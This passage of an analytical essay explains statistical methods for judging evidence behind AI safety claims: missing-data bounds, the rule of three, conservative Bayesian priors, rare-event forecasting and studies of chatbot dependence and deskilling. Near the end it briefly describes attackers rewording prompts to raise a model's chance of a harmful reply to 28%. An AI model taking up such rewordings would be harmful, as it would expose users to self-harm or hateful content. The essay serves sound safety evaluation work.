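The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers had changed the indicators and, according to the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*), made several of them stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the three most transparent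 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, a penalty for missing data may lead companies to disclose little more than the minimum.

A penalty could also punish developers for being new. A start-up with no predecessor model would lack long-term data through no fault of its own, and an established company would get a better rating partly for being older. If the reviewer applies only a limit, the start-up's model will still get the lower rating, but that rating will be accurate because less is known about the model.

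IQWiG takes a similar approach to rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a large trial. It sees no convincing reason to relax its ranking of study designs, because these patients also have a right to the most reliable information possible. But it may accept a p-value of up to 10% instead of 5% if the assessors justify this in advance. An AI reviewer could likewise accept a less certain conclusion about a new kind of model, as long as they clearly state that they used a weaker standard.

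Double counting is a more practical danger. Replying to the Future of Life Institute's survey is one of the index's 37 indicators. A company that doesn't reply can therefore lose marks once for not replying and again on whistleblowing or internal use, where the reviewers now have less evidence. In a GRADE rating, reviewers can avoid this by assigning each gap to one heading. The 200 missing users in Claim B belong under risk of bias, and the months after the follow-up ended belong under indirectness. A reviewer who has lowered the rating for indirectness shouldn't lower it again for "missing long-term data".

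The objection that a penalty treats an undisclosed practice as a bad one is strongest against ratings of companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies publish relatively few voluntary commitments, perhaps partly because their government regulates them through binding rules and official standards. A low score for not disclosing could then reflect a company's legal system more than how careful the company is.

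This objection has less force against a rating of certainty, because such a rating describes the evidence, not the model. The statement "We are very uncertain whether at most 3% of regular users will become dependent" is true of any model that nobody has studied, whether it is harmless or harmful. The wording has to stay this neutral, because the objection would apply in full if a developer or a newspaper shortened "very low certainty" to "very low safety".

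Some secrecy is also justified. The results of a test for help with biological weapons may contain dangerous details, and a study of users may contain private conversations. In these cases, a developer can show the full results to an independent evaluator who is free to say publicly whether the results support the claim. Stelling and colleagues give credit on some criteria when a third party checks a company's practices. It seems reasonable to apply the penalty only when a developer has relevant results and hasn't shown them to anyone independent.

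### The 200 missing users

When people are lost during a study, a reviewer can calculate how much their missing data might change the result. In the follow-up of 1,000 users for Claim B, 16 were known to be dependent after six months and 200 were missing. The true rate was therefore between 1.6%, if none of the missing users was dependent, and 21.6%, if all of them were.

These figures are worst-case bounds, an approach to incomplete data that the economist Charles Manski developed. They require no assumption about the people who left, so nobody can dispute them on that ground, but they are often too wide to be useful. Here the lower bound is below the 3% threshold and the upper bound is above it, and hardly anyone would believe the upper one.

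A tipping-point analysis is more informative. The reviewer works out how bad outcomes among the missing users would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether that is plausible. The rate in the whole group reaches 3% when 30 of the 1,000 users are dependent. Since 16 are already known to be, the rate would reach 3% if 14 of the 200 missing users were also dependent. That is 7% of the missing users, or 3.5 times the rate among those who stayed.

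| Dependent users among the 200 missing | Rate among the missing | Rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2%, the same as those who stayed | 2.0% |
| 8 | 4% | 2.4% |
| 14 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 21.6% |

A company that reports "2% of users" based on the 800 who finished is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the second row of figures is correct.

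Whether 7% is plausible depends on why people left. Some probably lost interest in both the chatbot and the study, and few of them would be dependent. Others may have left because questions about loneliness had become uncomfortable. If 30 of the 200 left for that reason and nearly half of those 30 were dependent, the rate would reach 3% even if none of the others were. This isn't the most likely explanation, but the study doesn't rule it out.

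Chance narrows the margin further. Even with no dropouts, 16 cases among 800 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.2%, which extends slightly past the threshold.

The reviewer should therefore lower the rating by one level for the missing users. The evidence for Claim B started at low, so it is now very low, the lowest level in GRADE.

Losing fewer users would have been much less damaging. If 950 users had completed the study and 2% of them (19 people) had been dependent, the overall rate could have reached 3% only if at least 11 of the 50 missing users were dependent. That is 22% of the missing users, or 11 times the rate among those who completed the study, so a reviewer could reasonably have decided not to lower the rating.

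If the 200 consented to it, the company could check usage records to see whether they still talk to the chatbot and for how long. Most drug trials have no such records, so researchers can't tell whether a patient who stops answering letters is still taking the tablets. If nearly all of the 200 had stopped using the chatbot, a rate of 7% would be hard to believe. The company could also pay a random sample of them to answer one last questionnaire. Either step would cost far less than a new study, and a good result could justify restoring the level.

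### When there are no data at all

The bounds for Claim B were fairly narrow because 80% of the users finished the study. But the claim is about dependence after 12 months, and the study ended after six. Data for the twelfth month are missing for all 1,000 users, so the worst-case bounds run from 0% to 100%.

Starting with more people, even a million users followed for six months, would not have narrowed the bounds for the twelfth month. A tipping-point analysis doesn't help either, because it needs an observed rate to compare with the missing one.

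Only an assumption can narrow the range. If the company assumed that everyone who was dependent at six months was still dependent at twelve, the lower bound would rise to 1.6%, but the upper bound would remain 100%, since everyone else could have become dependent in the meantime. To reduce the upper bound, the company would have to assume a limit on the number of new cases in the second half of the year. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range but are harder to believe, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

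An assumption can be reasonable even without data from the new model. It can be based on studies of other chatbots or on what psychologists know about how dependence develops. But the company should state the assumption beside the rating, so that readers who reject it know the conclusion no longer follows.

For Claim C, the company knows that 5% of users would have the bad outcome in a year without the model. It has no data on the rate with the model, so that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The model could therefore lower the rate by up to 5 percentage points or raise it by up to 95, while Claim C is true only if any rise is below 0.1 percentage points. Until the company finds relevant studies of other chatbots or runs its own comparison, it can support Claim C only by assuming that the claim is true.

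## Harms too rare to appear in testing

Unlike Claim C, Claim A is based on data from 300,000 replayed conversations, none of which contained a reply encouraging self-harm. But a sample of this size would usually contain no such replies even if they occurred at the threshold rate of one in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose every conversation has the same probability p of containing a harmful reply, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

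(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is called the rule of three. The drug guideline ICH E1's limit of 3% for 100 patients without a serious event follows from the same rule.

For Claim A, the bound is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the billion conversations expected in the first year would include 10,000 harmful replies, ten times as many as the threshold allows. The table shows how easily a harmful model could pass the test.

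| True rate | Harmful replies in a billion conversations | Chance that 300,000 are all clean | Chance that 3 million are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in a million (the threshold) | 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 3 in a million | 3,000 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5% | Almost none |

The company would need about 3 million conversations without a harmful reply to bring the bound down to the threshold. That is feasible, since OpenAI's study of deployment simulation used about 1.3 million. But the model's rate of harmful replies would have to be well below the threshold for it to have much chance of passing. A model with half the permitted rate would produce no harmful replies in 3 million conversations only 22% of the time. A single harmful reply raises the bound for n conversations from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 4.7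 million conversations.

The reviewer should therefore lower Claim A's rating from moderate to low for imprecision, because the plausible range runs from zero to ten times the threshold. With 3 million clean conversations, the rating could have stayed moderate.

The 300,000 conversations still provide some evidence. OpenAI found unsafe replies about self-harm in roughly 4 of every 100,000 real uses of GPT-5.4, though that category may include more than encouragement of self-harm. A model with that rate would have produced about 12 such replies in the company's sample, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

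### Imperfect graders and related conversations

An automated grader will miss some harmful replies. If it catches 80% of them, 300,000 graded conversations provide only as much evidence as 240,000 perfectly graded ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful replies rises to 3/240,000, or 1.25 in 100,000, or up to 12,500 harmful replies a year. The company would need 3.75 million clean conversations instead of 3 million.

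The 80% is an estimate. If it came from a test in which the grader caught 40 of 50 replies known to be harmful, the true share could be as low as 66%, which would put the bound at about 1.5 in 100,000. The grader might also catch every case of explicit encouragement but miss every sympathetic reply that agrees the user's situation is hopeless. In that case, even a hundred million conversations with no flagged replies would give no evidence about how often the model writes such sympathetic replies.

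The rule of three also assumes independent trials. The company meets this assumption if it picks single conversations at random from all its traffic. If it instead picks 30,000 users and replays ten conversations from each, the sample provides less information than 300,000 conversations from different people, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of conversations per user and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.2, the 300,000 conversations are equivalent to about 107,000 independent ones, and the bound is 2.8 in 100,000. If all of a user's conversations turn out the same way (r = 1), the sample is equivalent to only 30,000 independent conversations, and the bound is 1 in 10,000.

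A change in the mix of conversations can also undermine a bound based on testing. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study protection systems that are not tested on each type of demand in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. For a simple AI case, suppose that only conversations about emotional distress can lead to encouragement of self-harm, and that they make up 1% of the company's sample. The company then has just 3,000 relevant tests, and the rate among such conversations could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If their share rises to 3% next year, the bound on the overall rate triples to 3 in 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

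### The chance that the next uses are clean

A buyer may care more about what will happen next than about a bound on the rate. Bayesian statistics can estimate this, but it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the tests. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

Averaged over all those rates, the chance that n uses are clean is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + m uses are clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next m uses will be clean after n clean ones:

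(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 300,000 will also be clean is about one half. For the next billion, it is 0.03%.

That 0.03% is the probability of no harmful replies at all, whereas Claim A allows 1,000. Under the same prior, the probability that the true rate is at most one in a million is about 26%. This is low partly because the prior is uniform. Before any testing, a uniform prior gives Claim A a probability of one in a million and implies an expected rate of encouraging self-harm in half of all conversations. Nobody who had used the predecessor would believe that. A more sensible prior would produce a higher figure, but the company would have to justify its choice of prior.

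### How far failure-free testing can go

Engineers have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex computer system meets such a requirement. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the formula above adapted to continuous time. The observer should therefore give even odds of surviving a billion hours only after the program has run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

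An observer who starts with a stronger belief in the system's reliability can be more confident after the same test. Littlewood and Strigini describe this prior belief with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)) to the power of a. If a is 1, the observer gives even odds of surviving another b + t₀ hours. To give even odds of surviving another million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer has to start with b = 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior, and the test contributes a tenth of a percent of the million hours.

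The record of earlier products can support such a belief, but not a very strong one. If a developer's last five models all met a requirement, an observer with no prior opinion of its methods should give the sixth a 6/7 probability, or 86%, of meeting it too. Even this figure assumes that the sixth is like the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

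Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a military-style command and control system whose engineers tried to fix the cause of each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. Frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

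Claim A is much less demanding than the aviation requirement, because a developer can run millions of conversations in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made far more testing possible and deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they argue that as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides which outputs are correct (for an AI model, the grader) can be trusted.

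Some harms are too rare for this kind of testing to detect. If even one case in a billion conversations would be too many, the company would need 3 billion conversations without a case, which is three years of its expected traffic.

One alternative is to depend less on any single component. British guidelines from the early 1990s told nuclear assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate safeguards. An AI developer might reason similarly about a model and its filter. If 300,000 conversations with the filter off had produced no harmful replies, and the filter blocked 90% of such replies, the combined bound would seem to be one in a million, which is the threshold for Claim A.

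But that multiplication is valid only if the filter works equally well on the harmful replies this model produces. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Similarly, the harmful replies that a model's training fails to prevent may also be hard for a filter to detect.

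### Priors that err on the side of caution

If the result depends this much on the prior, whoever chooses the prior has great influence over the result. Strigini and Povyakalo note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Experts in critical software rarely learn the true failure rates of the products they assess.

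In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. They then choose, from all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor states only the probability that the software has no relevant fault. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, low enough for the software to have a fair chance of passing the tests but high enough to cause failures later. An assessor who begins 50% sure that the software is fault-free, and then sees it run for a year without failure, can be at least 83% sure of another year without failure at the same level of use. With a uniform prior, the figure would be 50%.

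It is hard to justify assigning any probability above zero to a language model being fault-free, because the model chooses its words partly at random and almost any reply has some chance of appearing. It is more reasonable to believe that the fault rate is very low. Suppose a reviewer is 50% sure that the model encourages self-harm in at most 1 conversation in 10 million, and has no opinion about how the other 50% is spread across higher rates. In the worst case for Claim A, that other 50% all falls on rates just above one in a million, which clean tests do least to rule out. The 300,000 clean conversations then raise the probability of Claim A from 50% to only 57%. Three million would raise it to 94%.

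This caution can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses of a program will be free of failures. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. If the assessor accepts only what that prior implies about three broad ranges of failure rate, the assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. They also warn that small departures from independence can significantly affect such results.

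They also discuss what to do when a test fails. Keeping the failure in the count and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious than fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the required total from 4,602 tests to 9,229. A developer that restarted after a failure on its tenth test would stop at 4,612. For Claim A, a developer that retrains the model after a harmful reply and reruns the same conversations has an additional problem, because the model may have learned to handle those conversations in particular.

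### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The methods so far record only whether each reply was harmful. They treat a prompt that leads to a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts like one that never does, as long as the one reply in the test was clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this lost information. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply will show the behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment:

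1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
3. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, set S(ψ) to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called a Gumbel tail.

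Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the tail is Gumbel, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
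|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer that tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But it should expect a set of 100,000 to include one prompt that leads to a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Other forecasts extended to 500,000 prompts. The method covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the tests.

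The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This lower rate of underestimation may be its greatest advantage for safety forecasting. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across a whole deployment, the average error was a factor of about 20.

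Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with freely written replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. The forecast uses only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can noticeably change it. For Claim A, the company would extrapolate from 300,000 conversations to a billion, a factor of about 3,300, which is slightly beyond the range that Jones and colleagues checked. Given the size of the errors, a forecast should count in favour of Claim A only if the predicted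 overall rate is well below 1 in 10 million.

### Sampling rare behaviour on purpose

A developer can also test more efficiently with stratified sampling, which means dividing conversations into groups and testing more of the risky ones. If conversations about distress make up 1% of use, testing 30,000 of them without finding a harmful reply would put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful replies among them, and of one in a million on their contribution to the overall rate. Reaching the same limit without stratified sampling would take 3 million conversations. However, the other 99% could also contain harmful replies, and showing by testing alone that they contribute no more than one in a million would take nearly 3 million conversations. Most of the saving therefore depends on assuming that the other conversations are safe.

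Importance sampling instead samples replies from a modified version of the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common. They then weight each harmful reply from this unsafe version by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

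Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

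In tests on five small open models, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues also showed why a single reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times each.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator usually can't use it without the developer's help. The published tests covered single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, and the judge that marked replies as harmful can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with only 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm an estimate of one in a million, the level that matters for Claim A.

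Other researchers break a rare event into more common steps. If a reply must pass six stages to become harmful, and a tenth of the replies that reach each stage pass it, the overall rate is one in a million. A tester can still estimate the pass rate at each stage from a modest sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this technique, called multilevel splitting, from statistical physics and particle simulation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses events that may build up over an agent's whole sequence of actions. It notes that multilevel methods need a score for how close each sample is to the event, and that a good score is hard to obtain when examples of the event are scarce.

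Checking such methods requires many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on toxic stories, allowing each method 14,336 samples. The reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from more than a million stories sampled directly. About 13 of those were toxic, so even the reference rate could be off by a factor of nearly two.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) provide a much better reference in *PosteriorBench*. They generated 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, from a small model called Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used simple text rules to label every reply for seven behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested whether various methods could produce realistic examples of each behaviour with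 little compute.

None of the methods gave accurate results with little compute. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving early. Training the model on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million runs of the model. Most of those runs went into finding the examples, a search that targeted sampling is meant to avoid.

Xun and colleagues also used the methods to estimate how common each behaviour was, with 960 replies per estimate. The best method without further adjustments was off by a factor of about four on average, and the better low-compute methods by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Methods that needed more than 960 replies to estimate well mostly gave estimates that were too low. A sampler that reproduces only some of the ways a model can misbehave leaves the others out of the total.

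One of their additional tests is close to Claim A. When asked an ordinary question about succeeding in life, the small model directly encouraged suicide in about 2 in 10,000 replies. Every method did worse on this behaviour than on the main tasks. Even an explicit instruction never produced it in as many as 10% of replies, the minimum the benchmark requires. A larger commercial model may behave differently, but developers shouldn't assume they can produce realistic examples of this harm on request.

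A high estimate from targeted sampling is a good reason to delay a release, because when such estimates are wrong, they are usually too low. A low estimate is weak support for Claim A and should not restore the level lost for imprecision, unless the developer has shown that its method gives accurate rates for equally rare behaviours.

### Where all these methods fail

A calculation based on past conversations cannot cover a new kind of use, for example if users start asking the model to act as a therapist or another company builds it into a toy. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and Jones and colleagues leave changes in use to later research. The reviewer has already lowered Claim A once because the users in the sample were writing to an earlier model. Future changes in use are part of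 the same problem, so Claim A stays at low.

The rule of three assumes that harmful replies happen by accident at a fixed rate, but attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then reuse it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If someone posted an equally effective prompt for encouraging self-harm and people used it 5,000 times, they would get about 1,400 harmful replies. That would break the limit in Claim A, even though the 5,000 conversations would be only 1 in 200,000 of the year's total.

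Finally, someone has to decide which behaviours to count, because every method described here needs a rule for marking a reply as harmful. Most of the targeted methods also need examples or a description of the harm. A test that finds no encouragement of self-harm provides no evidence about whether the model gives dangerous advice on stopping a medicine. The company should publish the list of behaviours it counted so that outsiders can look for omissions.

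## Harms that build up slowly or across a population

Developers search for rare harms by counting harmful replies, which misses harms that no single reply contains. Emotional dependence, for example, develops over months. A whole society could also get worse at some task even if every conversation with the model is polite and useful.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Those messages are a large sample for estimating how often the chatbot writes a certain kind of reply. But the sample for estimating how many users become dependent is 981 people, and another million messages from the same people would not increase it. Simulated conversations would not increase it either, because they involve no real users who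 could become dependent.

In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) call a model's immediate outputs its primary effects and the resulting changes in everyday life its secondary effects. They argue that the usual tests cover only the primary effects. Researchers have to follow people over time to study the secondary effects.

### Dependence and loneliness

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial could show whether some kinds of use are worse than others, but not whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. It also could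 not detect effects that take longer than four weeks to appear.

Other studies have included control groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which people who used a well-being app gained a stronger sense of belonging, while the control group changed little. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes severely lonely students in China who were less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to a chatbot.

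These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots generally make people lonelier, at least in the first weeks. But the well-being app was built to help, and the Chinese students had more to gain than most people, so neither result is strong evidence about general-purpose models. All three studies lasted less than six months.

Averages can also hide the harm in Claim B, which concerns a small minority. If 3% of users became lonelier by one standard deviation (a common unit for comparing scores) and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. A trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss that increase.

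The best evidence on ordinary use comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group over the two weeks, and that group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

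Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If that explains the result, a reviewer could read all their earlier conversations with ChatGPT and find nothing wrong, because the harm would be that they had talked less with other people.

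The effect is small, and emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Some of the benefit may have come from spending less time on a device, which 9% of the fourteen-day group mentioned. Only 76% of the fourteen-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered the final survey.

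When participants gave up AI models, loneliness fell further among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. This suggests that the effect may build up over time, although people who signed up early may also differ from those who came later. The study lasted five weeks, so it could not show what a year of use does. It also could not show whether one model is worse than another, since participants gave up all of them.

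One study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did last as long as the period in Claim B. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Users who kept up more intense or more confiding relationships with chatbots tended to have lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The link was weak. Users whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense than average had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use.

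Nobody assigned these people to use chatbots, and the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once. The influence may therefore run the other way, since someone who had become isolated for another reason might well have turned to a chatbot. The study also lost 63% of its participants, about three times the share lost in the follow-up for Claim B. If the most dependent users were the least likely to answer, the true link could be much stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured engagement and well-being, not dependence, so their study can't provide the rate needed for Claim B.

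### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI for part of their work may get worse at doing that part themselves. Testing the AI cannot reveal this, because its own performance has not changed. Researchers have to measure how well people do the work once the AI is switched off.

The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, where some doctors now use AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points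 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out that a change in the patients or the season caused the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

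| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss of skill like the one found in Poland. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Because skill varies from doctor to doctor, 13 doctors are also a small sample, however many patients they see. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed. The less experienced group was also still learning, and their improvement could have hidden some loss.

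The experienced doctors performed the procedures in the last phase an average of about four months after the procedures with AI. Neither study could show what happens after five years, or to doctors who have never worked without the software. Both are also very indirect evidence about a general-purpose chat model, since drafting a contract or diagnosing a patient in conversation requires different skills from spotting a polyp.

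### Changed beliefs and shared errors

There is less evidence about harm to users' beliefs. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that a model may amplify a user's distorted beliefs over weeks or months, and that filters designed to catch acute dangers such as suicidal messages would miss this. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites families who described weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and grandiose ideas, sometimes ending in a call to the emergency services, but rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts are good reason to look for the harm, but we can't tell how common it is from them because they include no count of users or comparison group.

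Smaller shifts could matter too. If a model led 1 in 100 of its 10 million users to distrust an effective vaccine, that would be 100,000 people, even though each of their conversations might look like a fair discussion of the risks.

Errors do more harm when everyone makes the same ones. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each misjudge 1% of prescriptions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong about 1 prescription in 10,000, so the pharmacist catches nearly all of the doctor's errors. Now suppose both accept the answer of the same model, which is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Each has become more accurate, but both are now wrong about 1 prescription in 200, 50 times as often as before. A developer testing the model would see only that it makes half as many mistakes as a professional.

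A doctor and a pharmacist might consult the same model without knowing it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that many services now share a few large models as components, and that each company usually sees only the parts it manages. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how often errors coincide. To find out, somebody would have to collect mistakes from many organisations and identify the model involved in each.

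### The study that Claim C would need

Claim C says that the model raises the yearly rate of a bad outcome by less than 0.1 percentage point, from a starting rate of 5%. The size of study needed to detect a rise depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise that is real, the number of people in each group is about

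n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.051, n is about 750,000. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples n.

| Rise in the yearly rate | People needed in each group | Additional people harmed among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 500,000 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 | 100,000 |
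| 5% to 5.5% | 31,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% to 5.1% | 750,000 | 10,000 |

A trial the size of Zhao and colleagues' could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if it reached about 11%. A harm can therefore affect 10,000 people and still be far too small for any ordinary study to find.

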